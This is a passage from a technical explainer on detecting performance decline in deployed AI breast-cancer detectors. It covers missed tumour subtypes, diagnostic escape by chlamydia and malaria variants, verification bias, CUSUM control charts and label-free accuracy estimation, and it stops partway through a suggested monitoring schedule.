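| All other kinds | 40 | 35 | 36 |
| Triple-negative | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Lobular | 14 | 13 | 7 |

Transpara did much better than the average radiologist on slow-growing luminal cancers and on lobular cancers. It did slightly worse on triple-negative cancers, but the difference was two cases and could easily be chance. All the sensitivities are probably too high, because the table leaves out cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed.

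Lunit's detector missed luminal cancers most often, while Transpara missed a larger share of triple-negative cancers. The products, patients and methods all differed. A hospital should not assume that one detector's weaknesses apply to another. Results for lobular cancer also vary. *Unique Molecular Alteration of Lobular Breast Cancer*, a review, cites one study in which AI found 80% of lobular cancers and another in which it found 96.6%.

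Some missed cancers are hard for anyone to see. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, radiologists re-examined cancers that either AI or human readers had missed. They saw no lesion in 29% of their readings of the cancers missed by AI, compared with 16% for those missed by humans. Other cancers may not yet have been visible at the time of the screen, and better software could do little to find those. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports on 46 interval cancers among women screened by tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces images in layers. Even in hindsight, radiologists judged 19 of the earlier screens (41%) to be normal. Doctors had diagnosed 17 of those 19 cancers more than a year after the screen.

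The choice of test cancers can also hide a detector's weakness. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* describes a Norwegian study of 200,000 examinations, in which Transpara's AUC fell from 0.955 for the least dense breasts to 0.857 for the densest. When the researchers counted only cancers found at screening, density made no significant difference. The decline came mainly from interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, so a hospital that tests a detector only on cancers its radiologists found at screening may miss the decline.

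The MASAI trial showed no sign that screening with AI support missed more of the aggressive cancers. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* reports 43 interval cancers of kinds other than luminal A in the group screened with AI, compared with 59 in the group screened without it. The overall difference in interval cancers between the groups could be due to chance.

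None of these studies reports a deployed detector that lost accuracy because a new form of tumour had appeared. They were not designed to find one, since none measured a detector's accuracy over several years as tumours changed. Such a loss is possible but unproven, and a hospital whose detector is getting worse should first look for more ordinary causes, such as a scanner update.

### Treatment, new definitions and look-alikes

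Treatment can change a patient's tumour. Drugs kill the cells that respond to them, and the surviving cells may behave differently. For example, some lung adenocarcinomas treated with targeted drugs turn into small-cell carcinoma, which grows faster and needs different treatment. A model's prediction of tumour type from the first biopsy may then be wrong for the current tumour. A model trained only on untreated tissue may also misread samples taken after treatment. Screening models are less affected because most people screened have never had the disease.

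Treatment changes the surrounding tissue too. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers patients who had had breast surgery or still had metal clips marking a biopsy site. It includes 18 interval cancers. The tool gave an elevated score to only one of the 18 preceding screens and marked the right place in three. Because screening had already missed these cancers, they are a poor measure of the tool's overall sensitivity, but the finding is a reason to check results for previously treated patients separately.

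Pathologists can also redefine a disease, which causes concept shift even when the patients, images and software stay the same. In 2016, an international group renamed one kind of thyroid tumour and dropped the word "carcinoma" because these tumours rarely spread. A model trained on older labels would still classify them as cancer, and those results would now count as false alarms.

Smaller changes in definition can affect a study's conclusions. Lehnen and colleagues reported that all nine invasive cancers found only by AI were luminal A-like, a category that required fewer than 20% of the tumour's cells to test positive for Ki-67, a marker of cell division. Some earlier guidelines set the limit at 14%, which would have put two of the nine, with values of 15% and 16%, in another category. A hospital should therefore store the original measurements along with the category and the version of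 the rules used to assign it. It can then relabel old cases when the rules change and test the detector against the new definition.

Finally, a harmless condition can start to look like cancer. In 2021, many people developed swollen lymph nodes in the armpit after a COVID-19 vaccination, usually on the side of the injection. On a scan, these nodes can resemble cancer that has spread. A model trained on images from before the pandemic would have had few harmless examples to learn from, and without the date and side of the injection it would have lacked the information needed to identify the cause of the swelling. This would probably lead to more false alarms, though only from systems that examine the armpit. Radiologists could ask patients about their vaccinations, and a hospital can record the answers and separately review the AI's flags for vaccinated patients. Because the problem was temporary,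 a threshold raised to suppress these false alarms would have continued to cause missed cancers after the swelling had become rare.

### The chlamydia variant that Swedish tests missed

The two best-documented cases of diagnostic escape involve laboratory tests, not AI, but they show how a widely used detector can help whatever it misses to spread.

Chlamydia is a sexually transmitted bacterium that often causes no symptoms, so health services rely on testing to find it. The usual tests copy a specific stretch of the bacterium's DNA until there is enough to measure. In 2006, scientists in Sweden discovered a variant that lacked 377 base pairs, or letters of DNA, in the stretch that two of the country's three common tests copied. Those two tests, from Abbott and Roche, gave negative results for people who had the variant. The third, from Becton Dickinson, copied a different stretch and still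 detected the variant.

Sweden's counties had chosen different tests, so the effect could be measured. *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (Herrmann, Törner and colleagues, 2008) compared the share of positive results in the first half of each year.

| Test used by the county | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott or Roche | 7.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Becton Dickinson | 7.9% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

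The share fell only where laboratories used the tests that missed the variant. In samples from late 2006 and early 2007, the variant made up 20% to 64% of chlamydia infections in eight counties that had used Abbott or Roche tests, which missed it, and 7% to 19% in four that had used Becton Dickinson's, which detected it. The variant had therefore spread into counties that could detect it, but it was usually much more common where it went untreated.

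Genetic analysis supports this account. Herrmann and colleagues examined 48 samples of the variant from different places, including a few from other countries. Five of the six genes they compared were identical in all 48, and the sixth differed only in samples from two people who were sexual partners. This similarity suggests that one strain had spread recently and quickly. The paper cites an estimate that about 8,000 infections were missed in 2006. Untreated chlamydia can cause infertility and ectopic pregnancy, in which a fertilised egg implants outside the womb.

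A simple model explains why a faulty test helps such a variant. Suppose that treatment after a positive test ends a fraction $f$ of ordinary infections, and the rest end naturally. People with the variant test negative and go untreated, so their infections last longer on average. Suppose also that the mutation makes the variant less infectious by a fraction $c$, known as its fitness cost. If recovery and treatment happen at constant rates, the average number of people infected by each case, $R$, compares as follows:

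$$\frac{R_{\text{variant}}}{R_{\text{ordinary}}} = \frac{1-c}{1-f}$$

The variant becomes more common whenever its fitness cost $c$ is smaller than $f$, the share of ordinary infections that treatment ends. If $f$ is 30% and $c$ is 5%, each variant case causes about 36% more infections than an ordinary case. This advantage grows as the health service tests and treats people more thoroughly with a test that misses the variant. Once a new test detects both equally well, each variant case causes 5% fewer infections than an ordinary case.

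The variant declined after Swedish laboratories changed their tests. Smid, Althaus and colleagues, in *Rise and fall of the new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis in Sweden*, fitted a more detailed model to data from all the counties. They estimate that the variant had already reached 1% of infections in central Sweden by late 2002 or early 2003, more than three years before its discovery. Its share was later between 30% and 70% in the Abbott and Roche counties and between 5% and 20% in the others, but fell to about 5% everywhere by 2015. The decline could be explained if the variant was about 5% less transmissible than other strains, or if its infections were 17% shorter. Both explanations fit the data similarly well, so the study does not establish which is right. The variant was still present nine years after its discovery, and a return to the old tests could have allowed it to spread again.

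### Malaria parasites without the target protein

Health workers in many countries diagnose malaria with a rapid blood test. The common version detects HRP2, a protein that *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, normally produces. Some parasites have lost the *hrp2* gene, so they do not make the protein the test detects.

Treating only people who test positive gives an advantage to parasites that already lack *hrp2*, though the test does not cause this mutation. Someone infected with ordinary parasites tests positive and receives drugs that kill them. Someone infected only with parasites lacking *hrp2* may test negative, go home without malaria drugs and infect more mosquitoes, which carry the parasites to other people.

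The test sometimes reacts to a related protein, HRP3, so parasites that lack *hrp2* don't always escape detection. *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2* (Watson, Tran and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an infection with only *hrp2*-deleted parasites still has a 25% chance of testing positive. About 52% of the *hrp2*-deleted samples in African surveys also lacked *hrp3*. Based on data from Eritrea and Ethiopia, the paper estimates that losing *hrp2* reduces the parasite's fitness by about 3.6%. Laboratory experiments suggest the reduction could be as high as 10%.

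By 2023, surveys had found *hrp2* or *hrp3* deletions in 40 of 47 countries, though that count doesn't show how common the deletions are. *Local variability in Pfhrp2 and Pfhrp3 gene deletions prevalence*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2024, gives pooled prevalence estimates for *hrp2* deletions of 35% in the Americas, 9% in Africa and 3% in Asia. Rates varied widely within each region. In Africa, they reached 62.8% in Eritrea and 51.4% in Amhara, Ethiopia.

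Watson and colleagues also modelled where the deletions could spread. The World Health Organization advises countries to change tests when deletions cause 5% of clinical cases to go undetected. The model predicts that if African countries keep using their current tests, 28 of 49 will have at least one region that passes that level within 20 years or has already passed it. The deletions would spread mainly south from the Horn of Africa through East Africa.

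The timing is very uncertain. In the model, deletions spread faster where malaria is less common, partly because people in places with a lot of malaria often carry several strains at once, and an ordinary strain can turn the test positive. But estimates of how common malaria is can be poor. In Yobe, a state in Nigeria, they range from 10% to 40%, which is enough to move the state between the lowest and highest risk categories. The model also assumes that countries without surveys have no deletions, so it may underestimate the risk there.

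Some of the clearest evidence comes from Ethiopia. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* (Woldearegai, Krüger and colleagues, 2025) reports on 74 samples collected before rapid tests were in wide use. Two lacked both genes, 21 lacked only *hrp3*, and none lacked only *hrp2*. Deletions were therefore present early, but the loss of both genes, which best evades the test, was rare. UNC School of Medicine's *Study shows Plasmodium falciparum evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostics in Africa* describes a later study of more than 12,000 people in Ethiopia, which estimated that the tests missed nearly 10% of *P. falciparum* cases. Ethiopia changed its testing policy in 2022.

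Drug resistance may now be adding to the problem. *High prevalence and emerging positive association of kelch13 R622I* reports that a mutation linked to partial resistance has become common in northern Ethiopia, where it is starting to appear alongside negative results on HRP2-based tests. Researchers found a similar overlap in neighbouring Eritrea, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Study reveals emerging malaria drug resistance and diagnostic challenges in Eritrea*. A parasite with both traits is more likely to survive whether or not the patient tests positive.

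But rapid tests do not explain every deletion. In Peru, deletions became common in areas that had never relied on HRP2-based tests, and nobody yet knows why. Wide use of the tests does not always make deletions common either. *Low prevalence of Plasmodium falciparum pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 gene deletions* (Kivecu, Mobegi and colleagues, 2026) reports few deletions in Kenyan samples from both before and after the country introduced rapid tests nationwide. Watson and colleagues' model puts most of Kenya at high risk, so either deletions have yet to spread there or the model overstates the risk.

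### How to catch an escape early

The best protection is a second test with a different target. A chlamydia variant would need to lose two stretches of DNA to escape a test that targets both. Watson and colleagues compare this to treating malaria with two drugs at once, which makes it harder for resistance to evolve. They also suggest using different tests within the same population, because a parasite that escapes one test may face a different one in its next host.

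The main alternative malaria tests look for an enzyme called LDH, but they are less sensitive than HRP2 tests. Some countries also need a test that can distinguish *P. falciparum* from *P. vivax*, another malaria parasite. When Watson and colleagues wrote, no WHO-approved test that used LDH to find *P. falciparum* could do this. A threshold such as the WHO's 5% is useful because a country that changes tests too early may miss more ordinary infections than it gains in hidden ones.

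The same principle applies to AI, though less exactly. Two detectors trained on similar images may miss the same tumours, so adding a second detector does not necessarily provide an independent check. An ultrasound or MRI scan records different physical properties from a mammogram and is more likely to reveal tumours that both detectors missed.

Health services should also **investigate an unexplained fall in cases**, using the share of tests that are positive as well as the number. Between the first halves of 2005 and 2006, the number of positive results in Sweden fell by 36% in the Becton Dickinson counties because they tested far fewer people. Their share of positive results did not change. The number fell by only 8% in the Abbott and Roche counties, so anyone who looked only at the totals would have suspected the wrong test. Comparing places that use different tests is especially informative,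 because a real fall in infections should usually appear whichever test is used.

Finally, a laboratory can **retest a sample of negatives** by another method. If a fraction $p$ of negative results are wrong and the second test finds all of these errors, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of $n$ is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In the Swedish counties that used Abbott or Roche tests, the share of positive results fell by about 1.1 percentage points. If the true infection rate had stayed the same, at least 1% of these counties' negative results in early 2006 were wrong. Retesting 300 of the negative samples with Becton Dickinson's test would have had about a 95% chance of revealing the problem. Repeating the original test would have missed the variant again.

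For cancer screening, this check needs far more cases. In the German study, Transpara left 14,133 examinations unflagged, and radiologists found cancer in 13 of them. That is about one in 1,100, so a hospital would have to review roughly 3,300 randomly chosen negatives for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed cancer, and many more to tell whether the rate was rising. A hospital can improve its chances by sampling more heavily from groups where misses are more likely, such as women with dense breasts or previous surgery, but it must then adjust for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall rate.

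## Detecting a decline when the true answers arrive late

Even with well-set thresholds, a service has to notice when the detector gets worse. The obvious method is to compare the detector's output with the true diagnoses and track the error rate. This is slow in cancer screening because few women have cancer, missed cancers come to light months or years later, and doctors rarely biopsy women the system has cleared. Services therefore also track indirect signs, such as the recall rate. These respond within days, but they can raise false alarms or stay steady while sensitivity falls.

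### How long a fall in sensitivity stays hidden

If a service screens 10,000 women a year, of whom 80 have cancer, and the detector's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it will flag 64 cancers a year instead of 72. Another possible change is a jump in the detector's recall rate from 13% to 30%, much like Mia's after the software upgrade in Aberdeen. The table compares each change with the variation that chance alone would produce.

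| What the service counts | Before | After | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged in a year, when all 80 are known | 72 | 64 | 3.0 |
| Cancers flagged in a year, when the total is unknown | 72 | 64 | 0.9 |
| Cancers flagged in a month, when the total is unknown | 6 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| Women recalled in a week, out of 192 | 25 | 58 | 7.0 |

In the first row, the service knows that exactly 80 women had cancer, so chance affects only which of them the detector flags. The standard deviation of the number flagged is $\sqrt{80 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 2.7$, and a detector that had not declined would do this badly in only about one year in 200. But the service cannot know the total until the missed cancers are found, which takes until the next screening round, two or three years later in most European programmes.

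At the end of the year, the only available figure is the number of cancers found. That number also varies because more women have cancer in some years than in others, so the standard deviation rises to about $\sqrt{72} \approx 8.5$, and a drop of eight is within normal variation. Detections would have to stay at the lower level for about ten years before the total shortfall reached three standard deviations. Monthly counts don't help, because a detector whose accuracy hadn't declined would still find five or fewer cancers in about 45% of months.

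The jump in recalls is obvious within a week. But the recall rate, $r$, depends very little on sensitivity when cancer is rare:

$$r = \pi\,\text{Se} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{Sp})$$

Suppose the share of women with cancer ($\pi$) is 0.8% and specificity (Sp) is 95%. If sensitivity (Se) falls from 90% to 80%, the detector misses twice as many cancers, but the recall rate falls only from 5.68% to 5.60%.

### Verification bias

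Doctors investigate only the women flagged for possible cancer and send the rest home. This can cause verification bias, an error that occurs when an evaluation relies on confirmed cases and the test being evaluated influenced which cases doctors confirmed.

In the example, the detector flags 72 of the 80 cancers and misses eight. Suppose that radiologists reading the same images catch three of those eight. The service then knows of 75 cancers, and the detector's apparent sensitivity is 72/75, or 96%. If its true sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it misses 16 cancers. If the radiologists catch the same proportion of missed cancers as before, they find six, and the apparent sensitivity is 64/70, or 91%. The apparent sensitivity has therefore fallen by less than five points, although the true sensitivity has fallen by ten. If only the people flagged by the detector went on to further tests,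 its apparent sensitivity would be 100% both before and after the decline.

Specificity suffers much less. A service that counts all 9,432 unflagged women as healthy is wrong about only eight of them.

In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), its guidance for British hospitals, the Royal College of Radiologists recommends auditing AI results against pathology or the patient's final outcome where possible, and otherwise against the radiologist's report or later imaging. The radiologist's report is available at once, but using it biases the audit, because a cancer that both the radiologist and the AI missed counts as a correct negative. A cancer registry can reveal many of these missed cancers, because it also records cancers diagnosed outside the screening service. Vara, which makes the detector used in the German programme, says it is linked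 to the registry for this reason.

A service can also correct for the bias by retesting a random sample of negatives, as described earlier, and weighting the result. If it retests one in 20, each missed cancer in the sample counts as 20. The estimate is right on average but varies widely from year to year. With eight missed cancers among 9,432 women, a sample of about 470 would contain none in roughly two years out of three, giving an estimate of zero. In the other years, the estimate would be at least 20. Pooling several years or several services reduces this variation.

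### The cumulative-sum chart

A control chart plots a measure over time and raises an alarm when the measure crosses set limits. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) explains that the chart is meant to separate ordinary variation from variation that has a special cause, which the hospital should then look for. The simplest version raises an alarm when a single value lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues) uses limits of this kind to pick out individual images unlike those in the training data. This method works well for detecting one very odd image but badly for detecting a small, lasting shift, because no single value looks unusual.

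The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they become convincing. It comes from factory quality control. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, give the two-sided form:

$$S_{hi}(i) = \max\big(0,\; S_{hi}(i-1) + x_i - \mu_0 - K\big)$$

$$S_{lo}(i) = \max\big(0,\; S_{lo}(i-1) + \mu_0 - K - x_i\big)$$

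Here $x_i$ is the measure in period $i$, and $\mu_0$ is its normal mean. The first sum grows when values run high, and the second grows when they run low. Each period, the chart subtracts an allowance, $K$, called the reference value, so that ordinary variation does not build up. Neither sum can fall below zero, which stops a long run of good results from masking a later problem. An alarm sounds when either sum exceeds a limit, $H$.

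$K$ and $H$ are usually multiples of the measure's standard deviation, $\sigma$. A common $K$ is half the shift the service wants to catch, or $0.5\sigma$ for a shift of one standard deviation. $H$ is often $4\sigma$ or $5\sigma$.

Suppose the service with 192 screens a week charts its recall rate, which is normally 13%. The standard deviation is about 2.4 percentage points, so $K$ is 1.2 and $H$ is 9.6.

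| Week | Recall rate | Rate minus 14.2 | $S_{hi}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 12.5% | −1.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 16.5% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 17.0% | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 15.5% | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 18.0% | 3.8 | 10.2 (alarm) |

A three-standard-deviation chart would raise an alarm only if the rate in a single week exceeded 20.2%. The CUSUM raises its alarm in the fourth week of higher rates, although none of those weeks was extreme.

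A lower limit would have caught the change sooner but caused more false alarms. With the settings above, ordinary variation would trigger a false alarm about every three years. That is tolerable for one chart, but a service with five machines and a chart for each would have one about every eight months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a tool called AIM-CU for choosing the settings. According to a conference abstract by Prathapan, the user enters an acceptable false-alarm rate, and the tool calculates the settings and the expected delay in detecting a change of a given size.

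The chart's mean and standard deviation must also come from a starting period in which the system is known to work well. If something was already wrong during that period, the fault will look normal on the chart.

### What the Emory simulation found

Prathapan and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, tested the chart on the Emory Breast Imaging Dataset, a collection of mammograms from four US hospitals. They took one examination from each of 12,800 women without cancer and ran the winning model from a 2022 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America. Each simulated day consisted of 100 examinations. After 60 days, they applied a filter that smooths out graininess, to simulate a change in how the hospital processed its images, and continued for another 60 days. They repeated this 1,000 times with different random selections.

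The filter raised the model's specificity from 83.7% to 87.6%, about one and a half standard deviations. The table gives the average delay before the alarm and the average time between false alarms.

| Limit $H$ | Reference value $K$ | Delay | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4\sigma$ | $0.5\sigma$ | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| $5\sigma$ | $0.5\sigma$ | 4.1 days | 990 days |
| $4\sigma$ | $1\sigma$ | 7.1 days | 14,979 days |
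| $5\sigma$ | $1\sigma$ | 8.9 days | none occurred |

The second row seems to offer a good trade-off, with far fewer false alarms for one extra day of delay. However, the longest intervals between false alarms are extrapolations, because each run had only 60 days before the change. The runs had 60,000 such days in total, so the figure of 14,979 days is based on about four false alarms.

Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. In a numerical test, Prathapan and colleagues lowered a measure from 0.86 to 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a shift of 0.6 standard deviations. The average delay was 26.5 days with $K$ at $0.6\sigma$ and $H$ at $4\sigma$, and 184 days with $K$ at $1\sigma$. An allowance of $1\sigma$ is larger than the shift, so the sum tends to fall back to zero even after the change, and an alarm depends on a chance run of low values.

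The Emory result shows that a hospital can detect a change in specificity within days, but the dataset contained too few cancers for the researchers to chart sensitivity. Specificity went up, but smoothing an image can also erase the fine detail of a small tumour, which could lower sensitivity. An alarm for an improvement in one measure is therefore a reason to check the other.

The simulation also assumed that the hospital knew each day which women were healthy. A later paper by much the same group, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026), removes that assumption. It charts the share of examinations that the AI called negative, which needs no labels. For a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the chart raised an alarm within five days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. These results are close to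 those for specificity, as expected from the formula for the recall rate when cancer is rare. In the same paper, 40 examinations a day, about the load of a service screening 10,000 women a year, were enough to give almost no false alarms over 60 days.

### When the detector fails one group of patients

A detector can get much worse for a small group of people with little change in its overall accuracy. If women over 80 account for 5% of cancers and sensitivity among them falls by 20 percentage points, overall sensitivity falls by only one point.

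Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, trained a model on 217,672 of the Emory mammograms. Its overall sensitivity was 67.9%, but its sensitivity for women aged 80 and over was much lower. Using a separate threshold for these women raised it by 4.7 percentage points, still well below the average. The model also appeared to perform worse for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women, but the data contained 67 suspicious images from that group, too few for a reliable estimate.

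The researchers then simulated a change in who gets mammograms. They fed the model 200 batches of 1,000 mammograms and charted overall sensitivity with a CUSUM. From the 101st batch onwards, they raised one group's share by 30 percentage points. When that group was women aged 80 and over, the alarm came after two batches, with four false alarms. For Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women, it came after one batch, with one false alarm.

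A real service should expect to wait much longer than in this simulation. The simulated change raised the second group from less than 1% of the images to nearly a third in a single step. Each batch contained about 34 suspicious images, whereas 1,000 ordinary screening images come from about 250 women, of whom two might have cancer. The labels were radiologists' suspicion scores, which were available immediately, so the simulation left out both the wait for interval cancers and verification bias. Kundu and colleagues show that the chart responds to a change in the mix of patients, but not how soon a clinic would notice that the detector had failed one small group.

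To detect a decline in accuracy within a single group, a service needs a separate chart for each group, and more charts produce more false alarms. With 20 independent charts, each with a 5% probability of a false alarm in a given period, the probability of at least one is 64%. A service can raise the alarm limits, which slows detection, or it can chart only a few groups where it has reason to expect trouble and review the others once a year with pooled data.

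### Watching the images

One way to avoid waiting for labels is to test whether incoming images still resemble old ones. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitoring platform on past chest X-rays from two NHS trusts. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes it. A separate neural network turned each X-ray into a long list of numbers describing its appearance, which the researchers condensed to 27. They measured how far each image lay from the centre of the collection, allowing for how the 27 numbers usually vary together.

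At one trust, the platform flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual. The researchers attributed about 90% of these to real features of the images, most often a badly positioned patient, and sometimes an implant or an artefact. Such a list is useful for quality control, but the number of flagged images is not evidence of drift. The researchers derived the cut-off from roughly the most distant tenth of these same images, so the method was bound to flag nearly a tenth of them.

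Accuracy can also stay the same when images change, or fall after a change that looks trivial. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays as a natural test. They concluded that performance alone is a poor guide to whether the data have drifted, and that detecting drift depends heavily on the number of images. Conversely, Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* that detecting drift in the inputs does not adequately measure its effect on performance.

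*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compared the real loss of performance on X-rays from other scanners and patient groups with the loss that various stress tests had predicted. The predictions of the best conventional test, which altered the sharpness of the images, had a correlation of only 0.30 with the real changes. A test that used synthetic versions of the X-rays, made to look as if they came from the other scanner or group, reached 0.93. Its rank correlation, which measures how well it ordered the changes by size, was lower at 0.49, compared with 0.13 for the conventional test. The effects of a change of patient group were harder to predict than those of a change of scanner.

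Synthetic images are a promising way to prepare for a known change because the original X-rays already have labels. Making them requires a generator that can imitate the new scanner, so they are of little help with an unexpected change.

### Watching the scores

The detector's scores are easier to monitor than the images and closer to the decision. Vara says it compares the scores of biopsy-proven cancers with those of examinations that did not need review by a consensus conference. The biopsy-proven group shows whether known cancers still score highly, but it grows by only a few cases a month and excludes cancers that everyone missed.

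Luis and colleagues used a CUSUM that allows for the age and sex of each patient. For every finding, such as an enlarged heart, they estimated the probability $p$ that the AI would report it in a patient of that age and sex. Each new X-ray then changes the sum by

$$W = y\,\ln R - \ln(1 - p + Rp)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the AI reports the finding and 0 if it doesn't, and $R$ is the change in odds that the chart looks for. With $R=2$ and $p=10\%$, a reported finding adds 0.60 and an unreported one subtracts 0.10. If the AI reports the finding as often as expected, the sum drifts down and resets at zero. If the odds have doubled, it climbs.

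Four findings triggered an alarm across two commercial products. One product reported more cases of haziness in the upper lungs than expected, and fewer cases of two abnormalities of the aorta. The other reported more masses in the centre of the chest than expected. The researchers had set each chart's false-alarm probability at 5% and made no allowance for running many charts, so they warn that some of these alarms may be due to chance. They also did not check the findings against a diagnosis.

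Even a genuine change in the scores has several possible explanations. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) mentions a method called Black Box Shift Estimation, which estimates changes in prevalence from unlabelled data. For a yes-or-no detector, it amounts to solving the recall-rate formula for $\pi$:

$$\pi = \frac{r - (1-\text{Sp})}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

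In the running example, suppose the recall rate rises from 5.68% to 6.5%. If sensitivity and specificity are still 90% and 95%, the formula gives a cancer prevalence of about 1.8%, more than double the old figure. But a fall in specificity from 95% to 94.2% would raise the recall rate just as much without any extra cancers. Roschewitz and colleagues designed their method to tell such cases apart by identifying prevalence shifts, covariate shifts and mixtures of the two. They tested it on five kinds of real shift in mammograms, chest X-rays and retinal images, and report that it distinguished the shifts accurately.

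Screening programmes can also compare the AI's decisions with the radiologists'. If the AI starts flagging more women and the first reader does not, as in Aberdeen, the cause is more likely to be the AI. This comparison is less reliable if readers see the AI's output before they decide. Luis and colleagues asked four readers at each of two trusts to accept or reject the AI's findings in ten sessions over three months. At one trust, where the readers were experienced radiographers with time set aside, agreement with the AI did not change. At the other, where trainee radiologists fitted the sessions around clinical work, the odds of accepting the AI's findings rose by about 8% with each session.

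Without diagnoses to compare, nobody can tell whether the trainees had learned when to trust the AI or had begun to defer to it. No individual reader's chart crossed its limit either. If readers do defer to the AI, they will disagree with it less often just as its errors matter more, so a service that uses disagreement as a warning should have some examinations read without the AI.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

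Some methods go further and estimate the detector's accuracy from its scores alone. They start from calibration: among cases with a score of 0.2, 20% should have the disease. If that holds, the scores of the flagged women add up to the expected number of cancers flagged, and the scores of the unflagged women add up to the expected number missed:

$$\widehat{\text{Se}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{flagged}} s_i}{\sum_{\text{flagged}} s_i + \sum_{\text{unflagged}} s_i}$$

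In the running example, the 568 flagged women would have an average score of 12.7%, which gives 72 cancers. The 9,432 unflagged women would have an average of 0.085%, which gives eight, so the estimated sensitivity is 90%. But if the unflagged women's scores were slightly too high and averaged 0.17%, the estimate would drop to 82% even though the detector's true sensitivity had not changed. An error of less than a tenth of a percentage point could therefore create or hide the decline that the service is looking for. Many products' scores are not probabilities, and a service would have to convert them using labelled cases.

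In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) tested several such methods on three public collections of chest X-rays. They trained models to detect three conditions, estimated the models' accuracy without using the labels, and compared the estimates with their true accuracy. The estimates were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on new images from the collection used for training, and by about five points on the other two collections.

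The simple method above failed badly at estimating positive predictive value. The best method uses labelled data to find a confidence cut-off where the share of cases above it equals the model's known accuracy. It then uses the share of new cases above the same cut-off as its estimate of accuracy on those cases. Flühmann and colleagues improved this method by treating flagged and unflagged cases separately.

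They also created two artificial shifts. In the first, they added white bars to the X-rays, mostly those of patients with fluid around the lungs, so the model learned to use the bars as a shortcut. They then tested it on sets in which the shortcut failed more and more often. The estimates fell by less than the real accuracy did, so a service that relied on them would have underestimated the decline.

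In the second test, they varied the share of patients with the condition from 5% to 95%, compared with 38% in the original data. No method worked well, and those that best followed positive predictive value also indicated changes in sensitivity that had not occurred. Even the lowest share is about six times the share of women with cancer in the running example, so the test provides little evidence about screening.

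Li and Kamnitsas (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, trace much of the trouble to overconfident models, especially when one class is rare. Their tool, MOVAL, adjusts the confidence for each class separately and combines several versions of the estimate. They report accurate estimates on natural and medical images with changes in how the images were taken. Flühmann and colleagues had found no clear benefit from a similar adjustment in preliminary tests. Until someone tests these tools on screening mammograms with follow-up, a service can use their estimates as a prompt to investigate, but should not report them as its sensitivity.

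### The change that no unlabelled check can detect

None of these methods can detect a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ if $P(X)$, the kinds of image that arrive, stays the same. The renaming of a thyroid tumour, described earlier, was a change of this kind. Better software cannot remove this limit, because each method computes a quantity from the images and the scores, and with a fixed model the behaviour of that quantity depends only on $P(X)$.

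Kivimäki (2025), in *Confidence-based monitoring*, tests a method called PAPE, which estimates a model's performance before the true answers arrive by reweighting old cases to resemble the new ones. PAPE gave the best estimates in tests on more than 900 combinations of models and US census data. Kivimäki acknowledges that it is not guaranteed to work when $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. It may also fail when new cases include kinds that were absent from the old data, which can easily happen after a hospital changes scanners.

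Only labels can confirm whether a model's accuracy has declined. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* proposes first testing whether the outcome has become more or less common. If it hasn't, the next test is whether inputs and outcomes still occur together as they used to. Because labels are slow and costly to obtain, the paper suggests substitutes from simple rules, medical knowledge bases or other models. But another model may make the same mistakes as the one being monitored.

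### A schedule of checks

*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) suggests a possible model for monitoring AI: the quality control that US law already requires for mammography equipment, staff and images. The Royal College of Radiologists sets no fixed intervals for checks and asks departments to choose a frequency that suits the device and its use. Luis and colleagues cite a programme at the Mayo Clinic in the United States with daily, weekly and annual checks.

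For a service of about 10,000 women a year, the delays above suggest the following schedule. Each check is listed under the shortest interval that can give a useful result.

| When | What to check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Whether every eligible examination received a score; processing failures; software versions in the image headers; the CUSUM of the recall rate for each machine | Lost images, unannounced updates, large changes in specificity |
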